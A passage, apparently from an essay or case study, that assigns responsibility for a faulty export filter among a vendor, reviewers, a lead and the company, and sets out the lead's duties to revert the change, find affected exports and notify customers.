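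The vendor could reduce such failures across thousands of companies, but it had no way to know what this customer's auditor wanted. The second reviewer could see the guess but had the least reason to doubt it. The lead had the clearest opportunity to stop this change, and could have done so by asking a question that would have taken him a minute.

The company was best placed to prevent this whole class of mistakes. One standing instruction and one test account would protect every later export, no matter who reviewed it. The people who control those settings should therefore answer for them, just as the lead answers for his approval.

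Once someone finds the mistake, the lead's first job as owner is to limit the damage. He has to revert the filter and, because it applied to every customer, find each export the company produced between the merge and the revert. He then has to check which accounts had closed sub-accounts and make sure somebody tells those customers before they rely on the files.
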